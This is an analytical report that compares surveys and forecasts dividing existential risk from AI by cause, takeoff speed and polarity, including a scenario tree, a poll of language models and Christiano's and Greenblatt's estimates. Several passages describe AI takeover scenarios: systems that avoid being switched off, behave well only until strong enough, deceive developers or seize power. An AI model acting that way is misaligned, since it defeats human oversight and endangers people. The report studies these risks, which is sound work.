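| Influence-seeking AI | Misalignment | Slow | Multipolar |
| Easy-to-measure goals | Misalignment | Slow | Multipolar |
| War | Conflict between humans | Not specified | Not specified |
| Misuse | Misuse | Not specified | Not specified |
| Other | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The two slow options differ in how the systems' goals go wrong. In the option about easy-to-measure goals, developers reward the wrong thing and the systems learn to pursue it, for example by reducing reported crimes instead of preventing crime. In the option about influence-seeking, the systems learn a goal that nobody rewarded, such as avoiding being switched off, and behave well only until they are strong enough to stop doing so.

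Misalignment could also cause a catastrophe in the two combinations that the survey did not offer as options. In a slow, unipolar takeover, one of many AI systems buys more computing hardware, improves itself and gradually pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition. In a fast, multipolar one, several systems become superintelligent within months, divide the Earth among themselves and use up resources that people need to survive. Respondents who expected either had to choose the nearest option or "other". At least a few of the descriptions written under "other" were variations on the three takeover scenarios, so the total for misalignment was probably somewhat above 50%. It could not have exceeded about 75%, even if every "other" scenario involved misalignment.

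Because of the bundling, readers cannot calculate conditional shares from the survey. Finding misalignment's share of fast-takeoff catastrophes requires knowing how many of the war and misuse catastrophes happen in fast takeoffs, which the survey did not ask. The table below leaves out the "other" category and tries three possibilities.

| Where war and misuse catastrophes happen | Weight of fast takeoff, given catastrophe | Misalignment share in fast takeoff | Misalignment share in slow takeoff |
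|---|---|---|---|
| All in slow takeoff | 21% | 100% | 57% |
| Half in each | 38% | 55% | 72% |
| All in fast takeoff | 55% | 38% | 100% |

All three rows fit the published averages equally well, so the survey doesn't even show whether misalignment has a larger share in fast takeoffs or in slow ones. Including the "other" category would widen the ranges further.

Bundling also makes changes of opinion hard to interpret. In the survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. They may have come to doubt fast takeoff, or they may have kept their view of takeoff and become more worried about something else happening first. Clarke and colleagues mention both explanations, but the data can't distinguish between them.

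### Answers from language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey of 241 language models from 33 developers. The survey asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, using wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 0% and 70%.

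Each model then had to name exactly one primary cause from a list of four, which Kauk put in random order for each request.

| Cause | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | AI systems that people cannot control, for example because they seek power or deceive their developers | 88% |
| AI race | Competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control to it | 10% |
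| Organisational risks | Accidents, leaks and thefts at organisations with poor safety practices | 1% |
| Malicious use | People who intentionally use AI to cause widespread harm | 0% |

The 88% measures how often rogue AI came first, not its share of the risk. A cause can come first among four with little more than 25% of the probability. If the models had given a probability to every cause, the average for rogue AI could have been anywhere from about 22% to about 94%. Malicious use could have had almost half of the probability in every answer without ever coming first. The answers also varied between runs. Kauk ran each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, and all five runs named the same cause in only 72% of the combinations of model and setting.

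The 241 models' answers are not independent opinions. Kauk cautions that they likely reflect training data, including published expert polls, and choices developers made when aligning the models. Of the models' explanations, 18% cited surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Much of the literature on human extinction from AI is about losing control of it, so the models' choice of cause could also reflect their training data. The results are better evidence of how current models answer questions about AI risk than of what will cause a catastrophe.

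Kauk did not ask about takeoff speed or polarity. The rogue AI category includes both a sudden takeover by one system and a gradual takeover by thousands. The AI race category includes evolutionary pressure among AI systems that eventually displaces humanity, which is a multipolar outcome. A model's choice of "AI race" over "rogue AI" may therefore reflect polarity as much as cause.

### How answer categories change the shares

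The experts gave takeover scenarios about half of the probability in 2020, while 88% of the models' answers in 2026 named rogue AI. Much of this large difference could come from how the researchers asked the questions. The table below applies different rules to the experts' average answers from 2020, without changing what they expected to happen.

| Rule | Figure for misalignment |
|---|---|
| Count the three takeover options | 50% |
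| Drop "other" and rescale the rest | 66% |
| Count all of "other" as misalignment | 75% |
| Move easy-to-measure goals to competitive pressure | 32% |
| Move easy-to-measure goals and drop "other" | 42% |
| Ask for one choice among the six original options | 0% |
| Merge the takeover options and ask for one choice | 100% |

The last two rows assume that everyone held the average view. With six options, everyone would choose "other" (25%), because no single takeover scenario has more than 18%. If the takeover scenarios were combined into one category, everyone would choose that instead. Real respondents disagreed, so the results would have been less extreme, but a forced choice would still have favoured the most broadly defined category.

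Moving the scenario about easy-to-measure goals to a different category is a reasonable reading of Kauk's list. AI systems that pursue a flawed measure of success fit under rogue AI, which includes flawed objectives. But competition probably leads people to deploy such systems despite the warnings, and Kauk's AI race category includes companies that put profit before safety until people depend on AI. War is just as hard to place, because an automated war that starts by accident belongs under AI race, while a deliberate attack with AI-designed weapons could count as malicious use.

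The two studies also asked about different outcomes. A permanent worldwide dictatorship that uses obedient AI could be an existential catastrophe, and the 2021 survey would have counted it as misuse. But it may not count as disempowering "the human species", since some humans would still be in charge. Kauk's wording may therefore have excluded some of the worst misuse before the models chose a cause. Wording also affected researchers' estimates of total risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

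These effects make it risky to turn survey shares into priorities. In 2023, a reader calculated from the expert survey that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and better cooperation might prevent catastrophic misalignment as well as war. The reader replied that the overlap between the takeover scenarios and the other two did not seem large. Even if that is right, Clarke's last objection still holds, because a share shows how often a cause leads to catastrophe, not which work would prevent it.

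### Newer expert surveys

Several surveys published in 2026 ask people to compare kinds of AI risk, and the format again has a large effect on the results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds, in which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. Assuming companies and governments add no further safeguards, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17% from misalignment.

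These are separate probabilities and cannot be rescaled into shares. Eighteen of the 24 risks had probabilities of at least 10%, which alone add up to at least 180%. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so a catastrophe from a misaligned system that designs a weapon could count under two or three headings. Experts gave probabilities only for risks within their own expertise, so different figures come from different groups of experts.

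In the survey, the ranking of risk sources changes with the scenario, although the scenarios differ in safeguards, not takeoff. Without new safeguards, competition between developers and misalignment each had a roughly 17% probability of causing a catastrophe. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, competition fell to 7% and misalignment to 9%. Both were then below environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, which were all at 12%. If safeguards can reorder the list this much, a change in takeoff speed plausibly could too.

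Open questions produce a very different ranking. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 7% for jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the emphasis on speculative, long-term risks. But the question was about worry in general, so the answers are weak evidence of what would cause a catastrophe if one happened. A researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely could worry most about unemployment and still consider misalignment the most likely cause of extinction.

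Survey results also depend on who answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a 2026 survey in which 72% of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to US national security. That result makes sense for people who study hostile states, and it concerns damage to one country rather than the loss of humanity's future.

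Smaller disasters may have different causes from existential ones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050. Forecasters most often expected these events to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. Accidents could cause most disasters of this size but few existential catastrophes, so the division of risk among causes at one threshold is weak evidence about the division at another.

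The institute's separate catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress do not divide the risk by cause. The 2021 survey did, but it tied only some of the causes to a takeoff scenario. A survey that combined the two approaches would ask each expert for every input to the risk-share formula, which means nine independent numbers for two scenarios and four sources. Four combinations of speed and polarity would require 19, which is a lot for people who rated their confidence at 2 out of 6.

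## A 2023 scenario tree of competition, takeoff, polarity and alignment

In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its staff's minds about AI. One of the two contest questions was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe through loss of control over an AGI system, given that AGI arrives by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The judges' answers ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

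Mo Putera and colleagues entered *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* in May 2023. Their answer to the question was about 6%, but they were more interested in catastrophes it left out, such as a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that happens because people control powerful AI. They put the existential risk from those at about 6% too, and urged the foundation to widen its priorities.

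### The threat model behind the question

Putera and colleagues thought the foundation worried mainly about one scenario, in which advanced AI agents arrive sooner than most people expect, some have objectives that nobody intended, and those objectives give them reasons to take power from humans. Carlsmith's six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) are a detailed version of this scenario.

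They objected to estimating this story on its own. Carlsmith's reviewers all used the same premises, yet their answers differed by a factor of about a million. If an author lists every kind of AGI catastrophe and makes the shares add up to 100%, a high share for one kind leaves less for the others. That is an advantage, but it constrains only how the total risk is divided. The total has to come from another source, in this case a forecasting website.

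They also tried to reconstruct the foundation's overall view from its researchers' published figures. They multiplied a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did), an 80% chance of a takeoff shorter than ten years and a 50% chance that AI systems defeat humanity, which gives 26%. This is a poor guide to what the foundation believed, because the 50% is based on Holden Karnofsky's view that AI systems could plausibly defeat everyone combined, which is a claim about what they could do if they tried. The 65% should also be left out, because the contest question already assumes AGI. Without it, the product is 80% × 50% = 40%.

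### The starting figure

The tree starts from a different 26%, the probability of any AGI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Putera and colleagues derived it from three inputs, two of them from Metaculus, a site where volunteers post forecasts. In May 2023 the forecasters gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100 (Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, 2018). They also gave a 46% chance that such a catastrophe, if it occurred, would be due to an AI "failure-mode" (*Ragnarök Question Series*). The third input is a 65% chance of AGI by 2070, based on a model by the foundation's researcher Ajeya Cotra.

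38% × 46% = 17%

17% / 65% = 26%

Every later step divides up these 26 percentage points.

### Four variables and their probabilities

Putera and colleagues adapted the branches of their tree from Clarke and Martin's classification of AI takeovers, which relies mainly on speed, polarity and alignment but also considers competitive pressure. They used all four as variables, and they allowed for aligned AI so that the tree would also cover catastrophes without a takeover. They call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, even if it misunderstands the request or does the job badly.

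The first three variables give eight paths, and each splits according to whether the AI is misaligned or aligned, which makes sixteen branches. The table shows every assigned probability, along with each path's probability, calculated from the three before it. All the probabilities are conditional on a catastrophe happening.

| Path | Competition | Takeoff speed | Polarity | Probability of path | Misaligned AI on that path |
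|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense, fast, unipolar | 60% | 50% | 60% | 18% | 70% |
| Intense, fast, multipolar | 60% | 50% | 40% | 12% | 80% |
| Intense, slow, unipolar | 60% | 50% | 30% | 9% | 60% |
| Intense, slow, multipolar | 60% | 50% | 70% | 21% | 65% |
| Mild, fast, unipolar | 40% | 30% | 75% | 9% | 65% |
| Mild, fast, multipolar | 40% | 30% | 25% | 3% | 70% |
| Mild, slow, unipolar | 40% | 70% | 50% | 14% | 50% |
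| Mild, slow, multipolar | 40% | 70% | 50% | 14% | 55% |

**Competition** is intense if AI companies or countries try to "win at all costs" for more than a year. A country might spend over 1% of its GDP on AI research, for example. Putera and colleagues leaned towards expecting intense competition, mainly because of the United States and China. They were much less sure about companies, although the leading language models at the time were only about six months apart.

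**Takeoff** is fast if it lasts up to about a year. Tom Davidson, another of the foundation's researchers, had written that it would probably take between 1 and 12 months. They read this as a better-than-even chance of a fast takeoff but lowered it to 50% because they doubted that hardware and software would keep accelerating. The only comparable improvement they could think of was the falling cost of genome sequencing. They used 30% for mild competition and report that using 10% instead would not materially change their conclusion. This is a weak test, since the change moves only 8 of every 100 catastrophes from fast to slow takeoff.

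**Polarity** depends on whether the runner-up reaches AGI before the leading developer becomes unbeatable. If it does, the outcome is multipolar. A longer takeoff makes this more likely because it gives the runner-up more time. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, by contrast, takeoff time cancels out because the runner-up must also complete a takeoff.

Their own data offer a rough check on these numbers. They list nine gaps between successive models that set records for training computation, and three of those gaps are longer than a year. If such gaps are a fair guide to how far a runner-up lags, a takeoff of slightly more than a year would end unipolar about a third of the time, close to the 30% they chose for intense competition. But the four most recent gaps are all under eight months, which suggests that a slow takeoff would rarely end unipolar and that the 50% for mild competition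 looks high.

**Alignment** is less likely with a fast takeoff, which leaves less time for safety research, and with intense competition, which weakens the incentive to do it. Putera and colleagues also think it is less likely in multipolar outcomes, because there are more systems to align. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful about such outcomes, because some of the systems may be aligned. The tree has only two options, misaligned or aligned, so it is unclear whether an outcome with nine aligned systems and one misaligned system belongs on the 80% side or the 20% side.

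They put the variables in the order of the table's columns and report that the final estimates are robust to the ordering. For someone with consistent beliefs, the order affects how easy the individual questions are to answer but not the final estimates, because the probability of "intense, fast and unipolar" is the same whichever part comes first.

### An error in the published summary

A short table of overall probabilities follows the tree, but two of its figures do not match the tree. The four fast paths add up to 18% + 12% + 9% + 3% = 42%, and the four unipolar paths add up to 18% + 9% + 9% + 14% = 50%. The overall chance of misaligned AI is the sum of each path's probability multiplied by the figure in its last column.

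| Outcome | Published summary | Calculated from the tree | Plain average of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| Unipolar | 54% | 50% | 53.75% |
| Misaligned AI | 64% | 63.9% | 64.4% |

The last column suggests that the error arose because Putera and colleagues averaged the inputs at each stage without weighting them by the probability of reaching that part of the tree. The plain average of 50% and 30% is 40%, and that of 60%, 30%, 75% and 50% rounds to 54%. The misalignment figure is about right only because the two methods happen to give nearly the same number.

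The differences are small, but one of them removes a finding. Putera and colleagues write that the tree leans towards unipolar scenarios. It is in fact evenly balanced, and the largest of the four combinations of speed and polarity is a slow, multipolar takeoff:

| | Unipolar | Multipolar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 27% | 15% | 42% |
| Slow takeoff | 23% | 35% | 58% |

The AI is misaligned in 72% of the catastrophes with a fast takeoff and 58% of those with a slow one. As described, the later steps use the probabilities of the individual branches, so the mistake in the summary should not have affected the final estimates.

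### Loss of control and everything else

Next they divided each of the sixteen branches into loss of control and everything else. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways that humans could not keep within acceptable limits, steer away from or stop.

The share of loss of control ranges from 1%, with mild competition, a slow takeoff and a single aligned AGI, to 70%, with intense competition, a fast takeoff and several misaligned AGIs. It goes no higher because the conditions that make loss of control likely also make wars and engineered pandemics more likely.

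The unweighted average probability of loss of control across the branches is 29%. Weighting each branch by its probability raises this to 35%, because loss of control tends to be more probable in the likelier branches.

In this tree, therefore, AI is often misaligned without people losing control of it. The AI is misaligned in 64% of catastrophes, but only 35% involve loss of control. Even if the AI was misaligned in all of that 35%, people still had control of a misaligned AI in another 29% of catastrophes. The tree's figure for misalignment could be either 64% or 35%, depending on whether it counts every catastrophe with misaligned AI or only those in which people lose control.

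That large overlap needs more explanation than Putera and colleagues give it. They introduce the aligned branches as capturing the risks other than takeover, which suggests that catastrophes in the misaligned branches would mostly be loss of control. But in their later estimates, at least 45% of those catastrophes have other causes. This can make sense if, for instance, a country fights a war using AI that has bad objectives but remains under human control. They may also have considered war and pandemics at each branch without asking how often a misaligned AGI would leave people in control long enough for either to happen.

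### Recoverability and the result

The contest asked about existential catastrophe, so the last step was to estimate how often humanity would fail to recover from a catastrophe. A catastrophe is unrecoverable if it ends in extinction, a collapse that leaves no group of people large enough to sustain itself, or a worldwide dystopia with less than a 50% chance of ending within 1,000 years.

Putera and colleagues put the chance that a loss-of-control catastrophe would be unrecoverable as high as 80% on the worst branch. For other catastrophes, their estimates range from 20% to 55%. They set the floor at 20% because pandemics and nuclear wars can be devastating even when the AI involved is obedient. The ceiling is lower than for loss of control because people who still control an AI system can probably limit the damage. Across the whole tree, 22 of the 35 points for loss of control (63%) are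 unrecoverable, compared with 23 of the 65 points for other catastrophes (35%).

Multiplying by the starting figure of 26% gives the result:

| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | Existential | Recoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Everything else | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Total | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |

The two risks are nearly equal because Putera and colleagues judge other catastrophes to be almost twice as likely as loss of control, but loss of control to be almost twice as likely to be permanent. They write that their main point would still hold if irrecoverability were above 95%. If 95% applied to loss of control alone, its existential risk would rise to 8.6%, against 6.0% for everything else. The 6.0% would still be too large to ignore, which is enough to support their recommendation, but the two risks would no longer be about equal.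 They also used single numbers throughout instead of ranges, so the original gap of 0.3 percentage points doesn't reliably show which risk is larger.

They compare their total of 11.7% with a later estimate from Carlsmith of more than 10%, which covers only misaligned AI systems that seek power. Their own figure for that source is below 5%. The actual gap is wider, because their estimate assumes AGI, while Carlsmith's includes the chance that nobody builds the relevant systems by 2070. Dividing 10% by the 65% that Carlsmith gives his first premise, about whether such systems arrive by then, yields about 15%.

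### Forecasts of the future used as weights for catastrophes

All the probabilities in the tree are supposed to assume a catastrophe, which makes them the right weights for calculating shares. But much of the reasoning behind them is about the future in general. The 60% for intense competition comes from asking whether the United States and China will try to win at all costs. The 50% for fast takeoff starts from Davidson's forecast of how long takeoff will last, which does not assume a catastrophe. The probabilities for polarity and alignment come from asking which kind of world has "more possible worlds" in it.

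Someone who believed those forecasts would have to convert them with Bayes' rule before using them here, because Putera and colleagues think the overall probability of catastrophe may well go up with intense competition, fast takeoff, several AGIs or misaligned AI.

Suppose that the 64% for misaligned AI is a forecast, and that a catastrophe is twice as likely when the AI is misaligned (the factor of two is invented). The misaligned branches then account for 128 / (128 + 36), or 78%, of the probability of catastrophe. If loss of control is more common with misaligned AI than with aligned AI, its share would rise from 35% to somewhere below about 43%, depending on how much of it the aligned branches contain.

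A defender could take the numbers to mean what the paper says they mean and treat the reasons as only a loose guide to them. The arithmetic would then be correct, but the reasons given for 60% or 50% wouldn't support those numbers, because none of those reasons concerns what distinguishes a future with a catastrophe from one without.

### Where mixed cases go

Putera and colleagues count mixed cases as loss of control. Their example is a misaligned, power-seeking AGI that leads to a full-scale nuclear war by making it harder for people to know what is true.

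This rule works against their own claim that other catastrophes matter, which is to their credit. If 10 of the 35 points for loss of control were mixed cases, counting those under the other heading would have made the split 25 to 75 and the claim look stronger.

The rest of the border is harder to defend. The heading "non-loss of control" is meant for malice or misuse involving AI that humans control, and several items on the list fit that description:

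- AI helps someone engineer a pandemic.
- AI makes a full-scale nuclear war more likely.
- A small group uses AI to hold unprecedented power indefinitely.
- AI-built propaganda tools help groups gain influence.

But the list also includes "value erosion", in which competitive and evolutionary pressures overwhelm humanity's ability to steer the future. This can happen without any misuse, and it is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The MTAIR modellers classed a very similar outcome, extreme Moloch, as loss of control. Open Philanthropy would probably have accepted value erosion as loss of control too, since the organisers told a reader that collectively losing control of an "ecosystem of AGIs" was an acceptable topic. In another item on the list, the "lame" future, humanity locks in mediocre values or institutions, and this doesn't require malice either.

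Military accidents count as loss of control if automated decision-making escalates a conflict that nobody meant to escalate, but not if AI-run factories build up arsenals so quickly that leaders deliberately escalate. The two cases might be hard to tell apart, even in hindsight.

The 65% combines misuse with conflict between states and with much of what Shah and colleagues would call structural risk, so it cannot serve as an estimate of the misuse share. Open Philanthropy could not use it to decide how to divide spending between guarding against terrorists and preventing an arms race.

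### What the 26% measures

The starting figure has a mismatch of dates. To find the probability of a catastrophe given AGI by 2070, one has to divide the probability of both events by the probability of AGI:

P(catastrophe | AGI by 2070) = P(catastrophe and AGI by 2070) / P(AGI by 2070)

Putera and colleagues use the full 17% as the numerator. That figure covers every AI catastrophe up to 2100, including those caused by an AGI that arrives in 2080 or by AI that never becomes AGI. If, for illustration, 3 of the 17 percentage points came from such futures, the result would be 14 / 65, or 22%.

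Another error works in the opposite direction. They define the probability of existential catastrophe as cumulative over the next 1,000 years, but the Metaculus question stops at 2100, so the 17% leaves out any later catastrophe. The contest rules did not settle which period to use. One reader commented that "will suffer" had no time limit, and planned to stop at the end of the century.

They describe the 65% as a lower bound, and dividing by 80% instead would give 21%. The 65% also came from forecasts of transformative AI, whereas their definition of AGI requires AI that can readily do all economically valuable cognitive work as well as a human professional. The contest's definition, which Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) repeat in their announcement, covers AI that can do "nearly all" economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. AI could reach these thresholds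 years apart.

Putera and colleagues answer that a wrong starting figure would change all the estimates by the same factor and would not affect their recommendation. They are right as far as dates go. The Metaculus forecasts have since moved a long way, to 35% for the question from Tamay and 25% for the one about AI failure, which would cut the 26% to about 13%. This would roughly halve existential risk, to about 3.0% from loss of control and 3.1% from everything else, and leave the ratio between them unchanged.

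The 26% and the tree probably cover different events, in which case the defence fails. The Metaculus question is about an AI failure. A forecaster might not count a nuclear war, or a pandemic that terrorists designed using AI, if every AI system followed its instructions. Putera and colleagues attribute most of the non-AI catastrophes in the series to nuclear war and biological risks, but these events also make up much of their 65%.

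In the extreme case where the forecasters' 26% consisted only of loss of control, the existential risk from loss of control would be 26% × 63%, or about 16%, and the risk from everything else would be added to that. The true figure is likely between 5.7% and 16%, since forecasters surely differed in how they read "failure-mode". Whatever the figure, the correction would not affect both categories equally.

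Some items on the list could not be in the 26%. The Metaculus questions require the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, or at least a fall in population of that size. A stable worldwide dictatorship might kill far fewer people, and a lame future might kill nobody. Both are existential catastrophes by the definition that Putera and colleagues use, so the total that the tree divides leaves out some of the outcomes it is supposed to include.

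They check their total of 11.7% against Metaculus forecasts. Forecasters there also gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would reduce the population by 95% or more, and 17% × 68% is 12%, close to the total. But the 11.7% is conditional on AGI by 2070, unlike the 17%. Using 26% for both would give 18%. The agreement has since weakened further, because the later reading on that question, which Metaculus opened in 2019, is 30%.

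### Objections to the pandemic and cyber risks

The entry did not win a prize. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six winners from 135 submissions and adds that a different panel could reasonably have chosen a different set, so the result is weak evidence about the tree's quality.

In a comment beneath the entry, a reader named David thought the analysis of engineered pandemics was wrong in several ways. If humans keep control of the AI, he wrote, it is unclear how an AI-made pandemic would differ from those health authorities already prepare for, and the usual measures should work.

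Putera and colleagues had argued that it could differ a great deal, because an AGI could help an attacker design a pathogen that spreads easily, causes no symptoms for a long time and resists drugs. The attacker could release several strains at once in carefully chosen places, and could target crops and ecosystems as well as people. They think the attacker has a large advantage even when the defender also has AGI. They add that losing 95% of the population might be enough to end civilisation, because the survivors could not reach the remaining fossil fuels without heavy machinery.

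One of them replied that AI might create highly novel strains and that the risk seemed "non-trivial". David answered that the defences would be the same in any case: early detection, quarantines, contact tracing and rapid vaccine production. He also doubted that AI below superhuman level could do the most frightening things people had described.

Both have a point. A long period without symptoms would undermine detection and quarantine, so "the same measures" may not produce the same results. But David's doubt matters for the estimate, because AGI in their definition only has to match human professionals. Later evidence on capability counts against him. According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), leading AI systems already outperform human experts on virology tasks relevant to creating novel pathogens. Doing well on such tasks still falls short of making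 and releasing a pathogen, and further short of making one that kills 95% of people. If better defences lowered the average irrecoverability of the other catastrophes from 35% to 25%, their existential risk would fall from 6.0% to 4.2%.

The nuclear half of the argument has weaker numerical support. Putera and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by Rodriguez of a 0.38% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, with an 11% chance that it causes a severe nuclear winter. If those rates stay constant, the chance of a severe nuclear winter by the end of the century is about 3%. They expect AI to raise this risk "considerably" but don't say by how much, and they did not use the figure to calculate the 6.0%. David did not dispute the danger, but objected that everyone already agreed on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and that the foundation's biosecurity programme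 already worked on AI. The author who replied had searched the foundation's grant database and found no such work. David explained that the work was spread across general biosecurity grants and the foundation's own staff.

David also pointed out that the analysis ignores cyberattacks, which he considered an important risk even when humans keep control of the AI. The author conceded, "I don't think we've actually thought about this." The omission doesn't affect the arithmetic, because "everything else" includes cyberattacks by definition, but the people who chose the 65% did so without considering one of the main things it covers. The author added that they should have spoken to at least a few researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work. David agreed, though he noted that getting estimates from experts is harder than reviewing the literature.

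## Individual forecasters who split AI risk by source or by scenario

The 2023 tree needed dozens of probabilities, and its builders chose many of them by intuition. Individual forecasters usually publish far fewer. Most divide the risk by source or by scenario but not both, so a reader who wants risk shares that combine the two has to supply the missing estimates.

### Christiano's split by source

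In April 2023 Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who defines slow takeoff by economic growth, published estimates of how likely AI is to turn out very badly, answering several versions of the question. He defines "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share human values or care much about helping.

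| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those AI systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other damage |

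The top two rows both include the 11% for deadly takeovers, so adding them would give 42% instead of 31%. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeovers, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for futures in which most people survive and AI does not take over, but humanity still ruins its prospects, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia or "driving ourselves crazy".

Takeover makes up 22 of the 46 points, or 48%. It makes up 55% of the futures in which most people die, and 71% of the total without the 15 points for other damage. These shares differ only because the definition of catastrophe changes, since Christiano's beliefs are the same in all three cases.

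Some of the 46% may not be AI risk. Christiano thinks AI could speed up technological change so much that something else kills people shortly afterwards, and he would not describe those deaths as coming "from AI". If half of the 24 points outside takeover came from such cases, removing them would raise takeover's share of the remaining risk to 65%.

He also asks readers to treat the numbers as having 0.5 significant figures, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. If the total varied over that range while takeover stayed at 22%, takeover's share would range from 67% down to 33%. The only figure related to his job is the 15% for takeover by human-built systems. He would "definitely" not recommend deferring to the others, which cover the remaining two-thirds of the total and which he says he has thought about a bit in passing.

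### The takeoff that Christiano assumes

Christiano gives no probabilities for different takeoff speeds. He expects the world to be changing so quickly by the time powerful AI arrives that a lot will happen in the following ten years. This is compatible with a slow takeoff as he defines it, and a slow takeoff would leave plenty of time for wars, new weapons and bad political decisions. That may be why more than half of his 46% comes from risks other than takeover.

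A reader who expects one system to take over within weeks could not use the forecaster's shares without adjusting them, because the other disasters would have little time to happen first. The division of takeover into 15% and 7% does not help much either, because it separates takeovers by whether they happen before or after human cognitive labour is basically obsolete, not by how fast AI improved.

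In replies to readers, Christiano gave one figure for a particular scenario. He estimated that if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, the chance that human-built systems take over would rise from 15% to about 50%. If the 24 percentage points outside takeover stayed the same, takeover would account for at least 68% of the total. He doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation, since companies have commercial reasons to make their products behave.

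Another reader put the chance of things going badly above 95% if governance fails. Part of the large gap between this and Christiano's 50% comes from their different conditions. Christiano supposes that nobody tries, whereas the reader supposes that whatever people try is insufficient, which comes close to assuming the disaster. They also disagree, since Christiano said he had very little idea how serious the problem would be and had no sympathy for confidence in either direction.

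### A reply that puts most of the risk on takeover

One commenter answered Christiano with a rough forecast that gave takeover 24 points out of a total risk of 31%. The commenter set aside 33% for futures that fit none of the categories, gave misuse a 10% chance of being existentially bad, and thought people were more likely to solve alignment before AI could take over the world than after, by 60% to 40%. Applying these numbers in order reproduces the published totals:

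- Misuse: 67% × 10% = 7%
- Takeover: 67% × 90% × 40% = 24%
- Neither: 67% × 90% × 60% = 36%

Christiano and the commenter give similar probabilities of takeover, 22% and 24%. But takeover makes up 48% of Christiano's total risk and 77% of the commenter's, because Christiano assigns 24 percentage points to everything else and the commenter assigns 7. The commenter gave the lower figure because they thought the world is robust and derailing it would take active effort.

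The 33% that the commenter left unclassified could account for most of this difference. If half of those futures went badly without a takeover, the commenter's total risk would be about 47% and takeover's share of it about 51%, close to Christiano's figures. If all of them went well, the share would stay at 77%. Christiano has no such category and may have included similar worries in his 15 points for other damage.

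In a later exchange with the commenter, Christiano wrote that the world is reasonably robust against extinction but much less so against takeover and other failures that no outside feedback would correct. People might not notice their civilisation slowly adopting terrible values, for example, because this would be less obvious than losing a war. The commenter agreed with the whole summary, despite having given non-takeover risks less than a third of Christiano's probability, and suspected that their numbers looked alike mainly because explicit probabilities carry so little information on this subject.

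### Greenblatt's split by political will

Christiano's estimates of 50% and 15% show how much takeover risk could depend on people's efforts to avoid it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) bases its scenarios on those efforts. It has five scenarios, one more than the title lists, ordered from the most political will to the least.

| Plan | Who supports the safety work | Time or resources for it |
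|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | Ten years, with a slow and controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months, then a quick and possibly clumsy handover to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

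The estimated risk of AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Calculating the total risk also requires a probability for each plan. If only Plans A and E were possible, each 10 percentage points of probability moved from E to A would lower the total by 6.8 points. A 22% probability of Plan E would give a total risk of 22%, which matches Christiano's estimate. Plan E's share of that total risk would be 75%, because takeover is much more likely under Plan E than under Plan A.

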